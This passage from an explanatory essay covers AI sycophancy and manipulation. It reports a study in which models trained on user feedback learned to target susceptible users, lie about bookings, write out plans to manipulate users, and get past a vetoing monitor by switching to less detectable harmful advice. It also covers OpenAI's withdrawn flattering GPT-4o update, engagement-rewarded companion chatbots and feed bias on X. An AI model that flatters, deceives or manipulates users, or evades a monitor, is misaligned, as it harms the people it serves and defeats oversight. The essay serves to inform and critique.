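This also makes the behaviour hard to catch. An inspector who reads 100 random conversations will see, on average, two with susceptible users. Standard tests of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, found no difference between this model and the original. Simulmatics and Cambridge Analytica needed someone to decide which people to target, but this model learned in training to single out susceptible users without anyone intending it.

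Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's results on standard tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before the first could learn from them often helped. But in the booking task, the first model stopped lying about bookings and became more inclined to talk people out of travelling, which the vetoing model was less likely to flag as harmful. Lem had described the same thing in 1964, in a regulator that responded to its advisers' refusals by finding a measure they would not think to refuse.

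The researchers also let models write out their reasoning before they replied. In these notes, the models nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and in some they openly planned to manipulate her for her own benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an answer. The researchers suspected that training had taught the models to find excuses for whatever earned a reward.

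The study's obvious weakness is that no humans took part. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real people, or may reward things that real people would not. Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to behave like this, and they cite a concurrent study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people rating them. Their own study also used small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results do not show how a current system would behave.

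### Flattery in a product people use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

OpenAI's update is the best real example of the problem, because the company adopted roughly the kind of reward that the 2024 study had warned about and got a milder version of the result. The flattery was also far easier to notice than a model that singles out one user in fifty. Users complained, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. The episode shows that training on approval can make a widely used system flatter people, but not how the flattery affected their beliefs.

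This mechanism works only if people reward flattery. Participants in Fogg and Nass's guessing game enjoyed praise they knew was empty. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a flattering language model and were more willing to use it again, although it also made them less willing to repair a quarrel with another person. A company that measures success by ratings or return visits would therefore see the flattering model as an improvement.

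Companies that make companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a more direct reason to keep people talking. In a 2023 article, Irvine and colleagues described deliberately rewarding social chatbots for holding people's attention. Williams and colleagues cite the article as a documented case of retraining on real users' behaviour. ELIZA did not learn from its users, but when an app learns from engagement, a user's attachment becomes part of the training data.

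### By-products and design choices

Whether such influence is unintended depends on which decision one looks at. OpenAI chose to use thumbs-up ratings, and flattery was an unintended by-product. Irvine and colleagues chose engagement itself as the goal, so they intended longer conversations, though nobody specified what the chatbot should say to prolong them. A developer who instructs a chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving has chosen both the goal and the method, so the method does not have to emerge from training.

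An unintended effect can also become a choice if a company learns of it and lets it continue. Once OpenAI knew what the update was doing, leaving it in place would have been a decision to flatter people. Social media companies face a similar choice, because the alternative rankings slightly reduced polarization while people spent more time on X. A company that knows this can hardly say that keeping users interested requires hostility, although it has some excuse on Facebook and Reddit, where use fell.

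The conservative tilt of X's feed is harder to classify. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, which is consistent with a system designed to increase engagement that favours conservative activists only because their posts attract it. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a right-wing tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. But they also say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, and a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, by 33 to 17 per cent in the algorithmic one, so a user who counted posts to check for bias might well have concluded that the feed leaned liberal.
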